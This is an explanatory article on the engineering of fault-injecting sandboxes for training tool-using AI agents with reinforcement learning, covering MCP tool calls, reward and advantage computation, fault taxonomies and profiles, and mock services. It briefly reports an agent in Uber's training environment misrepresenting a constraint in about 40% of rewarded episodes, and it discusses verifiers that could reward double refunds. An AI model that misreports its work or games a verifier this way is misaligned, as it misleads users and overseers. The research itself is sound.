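# The engineering cost of fault-injecting sandboxes for training AI agents

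## How agents are trained in sandboxes, and why faults are added

A fault-injecting sandbox is a training environment for AI agents in which developers make some of the software fail on purpose. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling outside programs and reading what they return, for example to look up an order, edit a file or send a message. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the behavior in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts run in sandboxes, which are isolated containers or virtual machines that hold copies of the software the agent will later use.

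Sandbox copies of services tend to be more reliable than the real ones. Real services time out, refuse requests and occasionally return wrong data, and an agent trained without these faults is never rewarded for handling them. Some engineers therefore add the faults to the sandbox. This takes programming, machine time and maintenance, in amounts that depend heavily on the method.

### Tool calls, and an agent that gives refunds

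A tool call is a request from the agent to an outside program, together with the response it gets back. Many agents make these calls through MCP, a common standard whose official documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes the exchange. A program that offers tools is an MCP server. The application around the model first sends the server a "tools/list" request and receives each tool's name, description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments, then adds the response to the conversation. The model sees only this response to its call, so whoever controls the response can decide whether the agent encounters a failure.

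In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up purchases through an orders service, move money through a payments service, and write to customers through an email service. A customer reports that a $40 lamp, part of a $120 order, arrived broken. The agent should find the order, refund $40 and send a confirmation. It calls the refund tool, but the call times out after thirty seconds.

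After the timeout, the agent can't tell whether the refund went through. The request may never have reached the payments service, or the service may have issued the refund and only the reply was lost. An agent that calls again risks refunding the customer twice. The payments company Stripe, for instance, lets a business issue several refunds against one charge as long as the total stays within the original amount (*Refund and cancel payments*), so its rules would allow a second $40 refund on a $120 charge. An agent that gives up may leave the customer without the money, and one that emails a confirmation anyway may be telling the customer something false. The agent should first look up the refunds on that payment, and retry only if the first attempt did not go through. If the payments service always answers during training, the agent has no reason to learn to do this.

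### One training step

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The paper divides the training loop into rollout (one complete attempt at a task), reward computation and policy update.

For the refund agent, the trainer draws a task (the broken lamp) and starts eight sandboxes, each with the same orders database, customer and charge. The current model makes one attempt, or rollout, in each sandbox, and the eight rollouts form a group. They soon diverge because the model samples its words with some randomness. Each sandbox keeps its state between calls, so a refund issued at the third call is still there at the fourth. The rollouts cannot share a sandbox, because a refund from one attempt would appear in another attempt's records. Training therefore needs many sandboxes, and a single job at DeepSeek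 may request up to 32,000.

When a rollout ends, a program called the verifier checks the final state or answer and gives the reward. For programming tasks, it may run a test suite or read the exit codes of commands. For the refund agent, it would query the services to check that there is exactly one refund of $40 and that one confirmation went to the right address. The reward is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The verifier has to count the refunds because one that only checked whether a refund existed would also reward an agent that paid twice.

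The algorithm then compares the eight rewards with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual formula, as part of a method named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO):

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If three of the eight rollouts succeed, μ is 0.375 and σ is about 0.48, so each success gets an advantage of roughly +1.29 and each failure roughly −0.77. The policy update raises the probability of what the model did in the successful rollouts and lowers it for the others, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities. Some teams don't divide by σ. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web-research agent, subtracts only the mean, which would give advantages of +0.625 and −0.375.

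When the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage, so an attempt that makes nine sensible calls and then mishandles a timeout is penalized for all ten. If all eight rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. The Tongyi team therefore filtered out problems that its model always solved or always failed. Likewise, a fault is useless for training if every rollout in the group fails because of it or every rollout handles it.

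### Why training services are cleaner than real ones

Sandboxes lack faults largely because of how developers build them. Writing environments by hand is slow, so many teams generate them. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline in which software starts from the definition of a domain, produces tools and a database behind them, and then composes tasks with solutions it can check. Nothing in such a pipeline creates an overloaded server or a slow network, so the tools work reliably.

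Other teams deliberately remove failures. The Tongyi agent trained partly on live search and page-reading tools, but its engineers added an intermediate layer that caches results, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup source when the main one is down. The agent doesn't see failed searches, and the design, in the report's words, "insulates the training loop from real-world stochasticity". *MintAct* (2026) describes training a visual agent on recorded and synthetic websites that the team serves locally, and lists the absence of network latency and bot-detection failures among the benefits.

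Training runs for the coding model KAT-Coder-V2 kept crashing, according to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it, but a significant part of the problem was that the sandboxes were returning incorrect feedback, which corrupted the rewards. After the engineers cut the rate of these errors from roughly 16% to below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often.

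Injected faults differ from accidental ones in a way that matters to the arithmetic above, so this is not a case against injecting them. If the payments database in one of the eight sandboxes accidentally fails to start, no action there can earn the reward, yet the verifier records a failure and the update punishes whatever the agent did, however sensible. When trainers inject a fault, they know where it is and can make sure that the agent can still succeed. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep a task with injected failures only if they can verify that recovery is possible.

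An agent trained in a clean environment gets no practice at fairly ordinary skills, such as waiting before a retry, checking whether a half-finished action went through, noticing that a list stops too early, and telling the user that a service is down. Dong and colleagues ran agents on nine public benchmarks with realistic tools and logged 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510, or about 14%, were errors. They also cite results on AgentNoiseBench, a test that perturbs what tools return. On one half of the test, tool noise lowered GPT-5.2's score from 81 to 61 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet's from 73 to 57. Newer models have since replaced both, and the noise is artificial, so the scores show how sensitive these models were to simulated faults and are weaker evidence about live deployments. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same diagnosis of agents trained in stable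 environments. It describes building tool failures into training and reports substantial gains under noisy conditions, with no loss on standard tests.

Faults can also hinder learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) tested this by making random tool calls return a fixed message that the tool was unavailable. A small, 3-billion-parameter model tolerated faults in up to 5% of calls, but at 10% it learned more slowly and ended up performing worse. The final test contained no failures, so the experiment measured the harm from faults but not whether training with them helped the model handle failures.

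Researchers also disagree about how to score a group when only some of its rollouts contain faults. Suppose four refund attempts run without faults and three succeed, while four meet the timeout and one recovers. If all eight share one mean, the recovery gets +1, the same as an easier success without the timeout, and each attempt that failed after the timeout gets −1. Chen and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation separately for the clean and the faulty rollouts. The recovery then gets about +1.73, and the failed attempts with the timeout get only about −0.58 each. That seems a better way to reward recovery, but Dong and colleagues prefer the shared mean so that the faulty rollouts are not compared only with each other. Their agent scores higher on AgentNoiseBench, 29.1 against 25.9 for the method of Chen and colleagues, but the two methods differ in so many other ways that this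 hardly settles which scoring is better.

### Live services as a practice ground

The obvious source of real failures is the real service. It makes a poor training ground, for several unrelated reasons.

Providers limit how much traffic they accept. Stripe's *Rate limits* gives a ceiling of 100 requests per second for a live account and 25 for most individual operations. Chen and colleagues train on 32 tasks at a time with 64 rollouts of each, or 2,048 rollouts in all. If each rollout issued one refund, the calls would take at least 82 seconds, which is tolerable in a training run. The limit on reads is tighter. An account with few transactions gets 10,000 read requests a month, and 2,048 rollouts with five lookups each would exceed that in a single step. Refusals for excess traffic are real failures and worth practicing on, but here the training load itself would trigger them, in bursts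 that one deployed refund agent would rarely produce.

Training against live services also incurs fees. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports spending about $350 on search fees to train a research agent for 50 steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. It puts the search bills of two other projects at more than $2,918 and more than $4,300. Such sums would be negligible for a large laboratory but might matter to a university group. *WebSailor-V2* (2025) lists high costs, limited queries per second and inconsistent outputs as the reasons for building a substitute web from an offline copy of Wikipedia. Payments incur fees even when refunded, since Stripe keeps the original processing fee.

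Side effects are the more serious obstacle. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of substitutes for real environments, gives the example of web agents wrongly submitting, deleting or sending information. An agent early in training does such things constantly. A business can cancel some card refunds at Stripe, but only for a short time and only by hand, and by then the customer may have been emailed. Even harmless changes spoil the comparison between rollouts in a group. All eight rollouts must start from the same state, and nobody can restore a live payments account to its state before the first refund.

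Finally, developers cannot make a live service fail on demand. Suppose, for illustration, that each rollout makes one refund call and that one call in a thousand times out. A group of eight rollouts would then include a timeout less than 1% of the time. A batch of 2,048 rollouts would include about two timeouts, most likely in different groups, so neither could be compared with another timeout in its own group.

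A provider's own test environment removes the side effects of live calls but solves few other problems. Stripe's sandbox, for example, allows only 25 requests per second. Stripe also warns that the sandbox's delays are quite different from those of the live service, because it simulates the call to the payment gateway. For load tests, Stripe advises customers to simulate its service themselves, using delays sampled from real calls.

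### Four ways to supply the failures

Engineers can use four main techniques to produce failures on demand. A mock service is a program built to replace a real service, so a mock payments service could record a refund and withhold the reply. An intercepting proxy sits between the agent and a service and delays, replaces or alters the messages they exchange. Record-and-replay stores real responses once and serves them again during training, including any failures that were recorded. Service virtualization imitates a service's behavior using its specification or recorded traffic.

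The choice among them depends on cost, reproducibility and realism. Cost includes building the environment, running it, and updating any copy of a service as the real one changes. Reproducibility matters because training compares a group of attempts at the same task. If a timeout affects one refund attempt but not the other seven, the difference in reward reflects luck as well as skill. Realism is the hardest to check. If every timeout in training arrives after exactly thirty seconds, with wording that no real payments service uses, the agent may learn to look up the refund when it sees that wording, but still issue the refund twice when a real timeout looks different.

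## What an injected fault is, and how a realistic mix is chosen

The timeout in the refund example is a symptom, so engineers who inject it must also decide what caused it, how long the problem lasts and what the agent can find out about it. The agent's right response depends on all three. Engineers must then choose how often each fault occurs. Two research teams have tried to base that choice on data and arrived at very different mixes.

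### Faults and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard vocabulary of reliability engineering. It defines a failure as an event in which a service deviates from correct service. The underlying cause is a fault, which produces an error, an incorrect part of the system's state, that leads to the failure. For example, a bug in the payments service (the fault) might leave a refund half written in the database (the error), and the agent then receives a message that the server could not complete the request (the failure). A fault can also stay dormant, like a bug in code that no request has reached yet.

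One program's failure is a fault for the program that depends on it. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to tool calls, so an MCP server's failure is an external fault on the agent's side. The paper's tool, MCP-Injector, is a proxy between agent and server that produces the response a broken server would have given, without breaking anything inside the server. This kind of injected fault imitates a failure, and engineers have to decide separately which cause it represents.

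### Content, timing and persistence

Iannillo and colleagues sort tool-call failures by what the agent receives. In a content failure, a response arrives but is wrong or unusable. It may be an error message, a result that violates the tool's schema (text where the schema specifies a number), a well-formed result with false values, or a result with one small error. In a timing failure, the response comes late or never.

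They also sort failures by persistence, or what happens on later calls. A permanent fault recurs on every call until somebody repairs the cause. A transient fault clears by itself, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. The agent can't tell from a single response which kind it has hit. If the payments service returns an "unavailable" message and the fault is transient, a short wait and a retry will solve the problem. If the fault is permanent, the agent should stop trying and tell the customer that the refund will take longer. If it is intermittent, the lookup to check whether the refund went through may also fail.

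### One timeout with two causes

The refund agent's request can time out before or after the payments service writes the refund. The agent must resend the request if the refund wasn't written and must not resend it if it was, and it can tell which happened only by looking up the refunds.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) studied crashes and lost replies before and after this moment. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and services usually achieve this by attaching a key to each request and ignoring requests whose key they have already processed. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions, while killing processes, dropping replies and delivering requests twice at chosen points. Because the responses were recorded, the experiment tested the software around the model, not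 the model's judgment.

The most complete version recorded each action before sending it, used a key to prevent duplicates, and checked the target system after a failure. In 200 trials with a crash after the action or a repeated delivery, it never repeated an effect, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Xu then kept the key but turned off the check. No effect was repeated, but in all 100 trials where the crash followed the action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken place. If the action were a refund, someone would still have to find out whether the customer had received it.

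In a follow-up with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34, the target rejected the repeat because the operation requires the record to be in a particular earlier state. In the refund task, the payments service would accept a second $40 refund because it fits within the $120 charge. If the customer had instead returned the whole order, the service would similarly reject a second $120 refund, and a careless retry would do no harm. The same injected timeout therefore tests the agent only in the $40 task. If the sandbox's payments service discards repeated requests, the timeout doesn't test the agent in either task.

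Training also needs some timeouts that happen before the write and some that happen after it. Otherwise, an agent can earn full reward without doing the lookup, by never retrying if the refund has always gone through, or by always retrying if it never has.

### Faults with and without an error message

An agent can tell from a timeout that something is wrong, but not from a plausible wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how much this matters by testing six models on 24 multi-step tasks from an existing benchmark. Each run contained at most one injected fault. Three of the four fault types came with an error message: a timeout, a tool that had disappeared, and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a corrupted value of the right type, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. Another model, which was not told whether a run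 contained a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

The agents treated 91.3% of the loud faults as problems, and the rates for the three types were within a percentage point of each other. For corrupted values the rate was 58.8%, which overstates how well agents detected them, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free runs where the call had succeeded. Models with a separate reasoning phase noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one, though they changed their next action more often. Kraishan added a line to the prompt for one pair of models asking the agent to check every result, but it made no measurable difference. The size of the gap between loud faults and corrupted values may not carry over, because newer models have replaced all six and the judge could count only what an agent wrote down.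 Earlier work that Kraishan cites found a gap in the same direction.

Corrupted values had little visible effect on the final state of the environment. Two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and runs with a corrupted value matched a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Only the missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. But Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads can change what it tells the user without changing any record. This matters when trainers write the verifier. If the order lookup gives the lamp's price as $56, the agent may refund $56, and the refund verifier will catch it. If the false figure appears only in the confirmation email, a verifier that checks the address but not the text will reward the mistake.

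Real servers also produce quiet faults. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 833 discussion threads about confirmed faults, describes servers that keep running but work incorrectly, for instance by accepting a configuration setting without applying it.

### Evidence the agent could have found

Some quiet faults are impossible to catch. Suppose the agent looks up the refunds after a timeout, but the injector has removed the $40 refund from the list. The agent will pay twice, as a careless agent would, and the training update will penalize it for a sound decision.

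He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, exclude such cases by a rule. Their benchmark admits a fault only if some sequence of ordinary tool calls, within the agent's permissions, would bring contradicting evidence into its view before it first uses the false information. In symbols, some continuation of the run must satisfy

T_E < T_S < ∞

where T_E is the step at which the evidence is complete and T_S is the step at which the agent first uses the affected fact. The evidence must concern the same record and the same state of it, come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty response, and be independent of the injection. It must also suffice to contradict the false statement, given what the agent can know. He and colleagues note, for example, that a catalog price does not refute a price in an order, because nothing requires the two to agree. If the lookup gives the lamp's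 price as $56 and the catalog lists it at $40, the shop may simply have lowered the price. But if the same order shows a total of $120 and $80 for everything else, the agent can work out that $56 is wrong.

One of the four faults in SSCBench closely resembles the refund problem. An airline's tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not, and the agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false report. The agent had already seen the unchanged reservation in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. These runs therefore provide little evidence about whether agents ignore contradicting information, because most of the agents had not seen any when they relied on the report.

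Whether an agent checked the reservation depended heavily on the model and the interface. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none of its 30. When the team removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs with such a check fell from 61 of 115 to 18. Checking is part of the skill being trained, so it seems fair to withhold the reward from an agent that never checks, as long as a check would have worked.

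### Breakdowns that nobody planned

Trainers should discard a rollout that fails because the sandbox itself broke, but keep the score if the cause was an injected fault. A service can also return an error when it is working correctly, as when the payments service rejects a refund larger than the charge. The agent should respond sensibly to these errors. Kraishan's environments returned such errors in some runs without injected faults, and agents acknowledged them 90% of the time.

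These cases may look identical to the agent, so the injector has to record every fault it delivers. In Xu's original experiment, 500 trials on each of two platforms lacked direct confirmation of whether a reply had been dropped or delayed. Xu classified them as unknown and ran a supplement of 500 trials per platform with added receipts. One supplementary trial timed out during startup, before the first action, and Xu left it as a missing result without attributing it to the injected fault.

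A planned fault may also never happen. In 226 of Kraishan's 1,920 trials there was no fault to analyze, mostly because the agent never called the tool that was due to fail. The 226 do not include the fault-free control runs. In training, a rollout like this is an easy success mislabeled as faulty, which matters if the algorithm scores clean and faulty rollouts separately.

### A fault profile from bug reports

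A fault profile lists the faults to inject, with the frequency and persistence of each. Iannillo and colleagues derived theirs from public bug reports. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 open-source repositories of MCP servers and downloaded up to 200 recent issues and pull requests from each. After filtering, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o sorted these by type of failure and persistence for about $800 in API fees, or 1.4 cents a thread. Two researchers labeled 117 threads by hand as a check, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 for failure type and 0.80 for persistence (1 is perfect agreement).

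About three-quarters of the threads described no failure. Of the rest, 13,824 had a usable label for both type and persistence. The profile has 18 entries, one for each combination of six failure types and three kinds of persistence, and each entry is weighted by its share of those 13,824 threads. Permanent explicit errors account for 9,075 threads, or 65.6%. Explicit errors as a whole make up 71.2%, wrong or malformed content without an error message 19.1%, and late or missing responses 9.7%. By persistence, 91.3% of the profile is permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient.

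Bug reports leave many details unspecified, so the team set these by hand. A delayed response takes 30 seconds, half the connection timeout. A "minor mistake" alters about 8% of the words in a response, and an "incorrect output" alters about 35%. The profile doesn't include truncated responses or changes to a tool's schema.

The length of intermittent faults also required a guess, because people who report bugs rarely count the calls in a burst. The team assumed that an intermittent fault ends with probability d = 0.3 after each call, and calculated the probability a that it starts:

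a = d × (intermittent threads ÷ permanent threads)

For responses that never arrive, this gives 0.3 × 167/963, or about 0.05. The formula suits a service that alternates between healthy and faulty phases, where the faulty share of calls is a/(a + d). The released injector instead holds an intermittent fault for about 4.3 calls on average and triggers it on each call with probability a, so a missing response occurs only about 0.2 times per episode. Most intermittent faults the injector selects never reach the agent.

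The faults that agents encountered therefore did not match the mix in the profile. Over 450 test runs, 1,905 faults occurred, of which 99.5% were permanent and only six were intermittent. Permanent incorrect outputs made up 12.5% of the profile but 28.9% of the faults. The injector selects an entry at the first tool call, and a permanent entry then affects every later call. As a result, an agent that keeps calling a tool that seems to work encounters more faults than one that gives up after an error. Anyone using a weighted profile needs to count the faults that occur instead of relying on the weights.

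These faults were severe enough to lower the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. In the runs the team examined closely, agents treated even permanent faults as temporary and retried with slightly different arguments.

### A fault profile from logged calls

Dong and colleagues took their faults from the log of 177,700 tool responses mentioned earlier. The log comes from nine benchmarks that use MCP servers, web services, document search and file systems. A model sorted the 24,510 error responses into eight families by their wording and codes. A response can belong to several families, so the shares below are percentages of all matches between responses and families.

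| Family | Share | Recommended recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Server or gateway unavailable (codes 500, 502, 503, 504) | 33.6% | Retry a limited number of times with growing pauses, then switch endpoint |
| Login or permission (401, 403) | 17.9% | Renew credentials or ask for access; an unchanged retry is not enough |
| Timeout | 14.7% | Check whether anything changed, then retry or narrow the request |
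| Resource missing (404) | 10.5% | Check the identifier or search for the resource |
| Invalid argument (400, 422) | 10.2% | Correct the request first |
| Unspecified execution error | 8.3% | Read the message and choose a recovery to fit |
| Rate limit (429) | 4.5% | Wait, combine requests or use another permitted provider |
| Network connection | 0.3% | Treat as temporary unless it keeps happening |

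Dong and colleagues take the kinds of error from the log but ignore how often each occurred. When they build the training environments, the injector replaces each tool response with a failure 20% of the time. It gives the eight families equal weight and picks among the failures that make sense for the tool. If all eight suit a tool, each family supplies 12.5% of its faults, so the share of network errors is about forty times what it was in the log, and the share of unavailable servers falls from a third to an eighth. The equal weighting is meant to show agents rare failures often enough that they learn to recover from them. That is a reasonable aim for training, but the resulting mix doesn't estimate how often a deployed agent will meet each kind of failure.

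### Why the two sources disagree

In the bug reports, 91.3% of failures are permanent. The log doesn't label persistence, but 53.1% of its matches fall into four families (unavailable servers, timeouts, rate limits and network errors) for which the usual remedy includes waiting or retrying. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things.

People open GitHub issues for problems they think are worth reporting. If a payments server goes down for ten minutes and recovers, hardly anyone will open an issue, though thousands of calls may have failed. A bug that misreads one currency every time will probably get one issue, whether it affects two calls or two million. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that issues over-represent persistent, reproducible failures, and they call their mix a stress profile for that reason. To defend the mix, they cite a study of 520 software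 faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4% were reproducible, a majority but well below 91%.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) also cautions that its collection of issues records only the faults that became public, and it adds a survey of 41 practitioners about the faults they had encountered directly. Owotogbe and colleagues surveyed 55 server developers, who had on average experienced 20 of the 27 fault subcategories in the study's taxonomy. The surveys suggest that issue threads are a good guide to which faults exist, but they can't show how often a tool call runs into one.

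A log counts calls, which is closer to what an agent experiences, but it has its own biases. An agent that retries five times against a dead server adds five errors. Some of the invalid arguments and missing resources are presumably the agent's own mistakes, and some of the permission errors may come from how the researchers set up the benchmarks. The largest gap is in quiet faults, because the eight families come only from responses that looked like errors. A well-formed wrong value would go unnoticed among the other 153,190 responses in the log, whereas people do report wrong values on GitHub once they notice them. Sorting by wording also puts a momentary overload and a lasting bug in the same family if both return code 500.

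Neither source gives the failure rate of a particular company's services. For the refund agent, the shop's own production logs would be a better basis for setting the frequency of loud faults, and bug reports could be a source of quiet ones to add by hand.

### How often to inject, and which tasks to keep

A fault rate set per tool response affects long tasks more than short ones. If each response fails independently with probability p, a rollout with n responses has no faults with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At Dong and colleagues' rate of 0.2, a rollout with ten responses averages two faults and has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of having none. That chance is 33% with five responses and about 0.1% with thirty. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also sets its rates per step. It treats 0 to 0.3 as the main range and 0.4 to 0.5 as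 high stress, so 0.2 is fairly ordinary by comparison.

Even so, any one fault remains uncommon. If all eight fault families apply to the refund tool, a given refund call times out with probability 0.2/8, or 2.5%. At that rate, eight rollouts have about an 18% chance of including at least one such timeout. In the reinforcement learning stage, Dong and colleagues inject faults into only two of every eight rollouts, which lowers the chance to about 5% if the same rate applies. Engineers mainly worried about double refunds would do better to inject the timeout into the refund call deliberately.

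Drawing faults independently for each call also makes every fault short-lived. After an injected permission error, an unchanged retry avoids another fault four times in five, although the team's table lists such a retry as insufficient. Unless the injector tracks earlier faults in a way the published rule omits, agents will learn that repeating a call usually works. MCP-Injector's profile has the opposite bias, because nearly all of its faults are permanent.

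Both designs also determine whether a refund has been made when its request times out. MCP-Injector produces a missing response by holding back the request, so the refund never happens. Dong and colleagues' formula replaces a tool's true response, which implies that the tool has already run and the refund exists. Taken literally, the formula could even pair an "invalid argument" error with a refund that went through, which a real payments service should not do.

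The last step is to filter the tasks. Dong and colleagues keep a task with injected faults only if it has a recovery that a program can verify. A task in which the refund call times out passes if the refund list still works, but one in which the payments service fails permanently passes only if the verifier also rewards an honest message that the refund has to wait. Most tasks under MCP-Injector's profile would fail the filter, because its permanent faults affect every tool from the first call. The drawback of filtering is that the agent gets little practice with failures it can only report.

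A test can be unfair even when recovery is possible. Suppose the payments service reports success for a refund that it never recorded, and the refund list is unavailable. The task is recoverable, because an agent that sends every refund request twice would issue exactly one refund and earn the reward. But an agent that reasonably trusted the report would earn no reward, so training would reinforce sending duplicate requests. The rule in SSCBench would exclude this task because no tool call could have revealed the missing refund.

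## Mock services

A mock service replaces the real one completely. For the refund agent, engineers would write a small payments program that accepts the same tool calls as the real service, keeps its own records and moves no money. They control all of its code, so they can make it fail at any point. But they also have to write every behavior the agent will encounter, and the agent may mistake a bug in the program for an ordinary response.

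### Stubs, mocks and fakes

Programmers use "mock" loosely for any stand-in. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, defined narrower terms for software testing. A stub returns answers the tester fixed in advance. *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly's chapter on testing practice at Google, gives the example of a stubbed credit card service that reports success for every charge. Meszaros calls a stub that returns errors on purpose a Saboteur.

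A mock, in the strict sense, checks the calls it receives against the calls and arguments the tester specified, and the test fails if they differ. A fake is a working but simplified version of a component, such as a database held in memory. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) uses the same terms and explains how the choice affects scoring. A strict mock tests behavior, meaning which calls the program made, while testers using a fake usually examine the state those calls left behind.

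### Why the refund task needs a fake

Suppose the payments service is a stub whose list of refunds is always empty. The agent requests a $40 refund, the call times out, and the agent sensibly checks the list before trying again. It finds no refund and sends a second request, which would have paid the customer twice if the first request had gone through. If the list always contains a $40 refund instead, an agent that checks it before making any request will conclude that the customer already has the money.

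The mock service has to store what the agent has done so far in each rollout, because the right answer depends on it. A fixed script that returned an empty list first and one refund afterwards would be wrong in rollouts where the agent issues the refund without checking the list first.

A strict mock that expects exactly one refund request would fail an agent that confirmed its first request was lost and then sent another, even though the agent correctly issued only one refund. The refund task's verifier avoids this problem by counting refunds rather than requests.

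*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam et al., 2026) describes a customer-support training environment at Uber that stores state in this way. Its refund tool updates the order's status and adds an entry to the support ticket, so later lookups show the change. The main reward depends on the final state, but the team found that the agent had misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned it, so they added further checks, including a score for efficiency.

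Two parts of the efficiency score would conflict with fault injection. One lowers the reward as the share of calls that return errors rises, which would penalize an agent for faults the trainers planted. The other penalizes repeating a call with the same arguments after it has succeeded. An agent that lists the refunds at the start and again after a timeout would lose reward for a check it should make. Engineers who add faults to such an environment would need to exempt these calls from the penalties.

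### Building environments with a language model

Most mock services have the same basic design. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (Fang, Cai et al., 2025) treats every tool call as either a database read, such as looking up an order, or a database write, such as issuing a refund. An engineer or a language model can therefore build a service by choosing the database tables, writing a short function for each tool, filling the tables with sample records and writing a verifier that inspects them at the end of the task. Fang and colleagues applied this method to more than 30,000 tool definitions, which they sorted into over 1,000 domains.

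They then collected example conversations for training and kept those with tool errors if the agent still reached the right result. The final state can't be used to check tasks that only read data, so for these they required the agent's calls to match a reference sequence exactly. Taken literally, that rule discards an example in which the agent repeated a lookup after a timeout.

*Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, which automates the whole process. Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 generated ideas for 1,000 applications, such as shops and booking systems, and wrote ten tasks for each. It then used the tasks to generate a database, sample records, a tool specification, the Python code behind the tools and a check for each task. The average environment has 35 tools, 18.5 tables and about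 2,000 lines of code. During training, each rollout gets its own server and its own copy of the database file, and restoring the file resets the environment. The team ran 1,024 copies at each training step.

The pipeline ran the database and code it generated and sent any error message back to GPT-5, for up to five attempts. This misses code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74 and the other in 83. In a manual inspection, 44% of the bugs came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. Bugs blocked 14.0% of tasks by one model's count and 11.5% by the other's. About 4% of training rollouts ran into an environment error.

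The environments were useful for training despite these bugs. After training in 526 of them, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, a test of tool calling, and from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Wang and colleagues did not inject faults deliberately, so these results show that a model can learn ordinary tool use from generated services, but not whether it can learn to recover from faults.

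Adding faults would require changes to the training rules. Wang and colleagues' trainer stops a rollout and gives it a reward of 0 when a server returns a timeout or an internal error, so an injected timeout would end the refund attempt before the agent could look up the refunds. The tasks also assume the user has already logged in, and the databases contain no login data, so an agent that received an injected permission error would have no credentials to renew.

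One of the team's cases shows why the verifier should inspect the database. A tool error misled an agent into creating a duplicate event and adding a session to it instead of to the original. The later calls all succeeded, so a judge that read only the transcript might have accepted the result. Comparing the database before and after showed that the original event hadn't changed.

### Tev and environments generated from a seed

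*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses language models only at the start, where coding agents helped write a set of generators, along with their verifiers and reference solutions. Each generator is a program that takes a seed and a size and produces an environment without calling a model, in a median of 30 seconds of processor time. The same seed always produces the same environment. The published collection has 1,170 environments.

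A generator first builds a complete and correct "latent world", such as the customers, products and transactions of a retail company. It uses the same seed to draw a defect plan, which lists the records to damage and how to damage them. It then writes the world to files, confirms that it can recover the world exactly from them, and applies the damage. In one task, the agent receives six months of messy retail data and has to build a clean database. Every type of damage is reversible, so the files still determine the right answer, and the verifier compares the agent's work with the hidden original. The design thus guarantees that the agent could have found the truth, whereas SSCBench has to check this case by case.

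Tev's tasks involve files and terminals, and the damage is in place before the agent's first action, so Tev does not simulate a service that fails mid-task. Its method should still work for such a service. One seed could determine the customer, the $120 order, the broken lamp and a fault plan in which the first refund request goes through but its reply is lost. The program that generates the plan could also calculate how many refunds should exist at the end.

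Difficult faults produce more groups in which every rollout fails and the model learns nothing. With a 5% chance of success, this happens to 66% of groups of eight. Hu and colleagues get a training signal from such groups by adding partial credit:

R = P + 0.25 Φ

P is 1 if the verifier accepts the submitted work and 0 otherwise. Φ measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the work is correct in the final state. In the refund task, an agent that issues exactly one refund but forgets the email would score higher than one that does neither. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the team's partial-credit method raised the average score on a set of long computing and mathematics tasks from 0.25 with the pass-or-fail reward alone to 0.29.

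The drawback is that each new kind of workflow needs its own generator and checks, whereas Agent World Model needs little more than a list of website names.

### Where the fault goes

A fault hook is a point in the service's code where the program checks whether it should fail. This pseudocode places three hooks in the refund tool:

```
refund(charge, amount):
    fault = plan.next("refund")

    if fault == LOST_REQUEST:
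        log(fault)
        return NO_REPLY              # no refund exists

    if amount > charge.total - refunded(charge):
        return ERROR("amount too large")

    save refund in database

    if fault == HALF_DONE:
        log(fault)
        return ERROR("internal error")   # order not updated

    mark order as partly refunded

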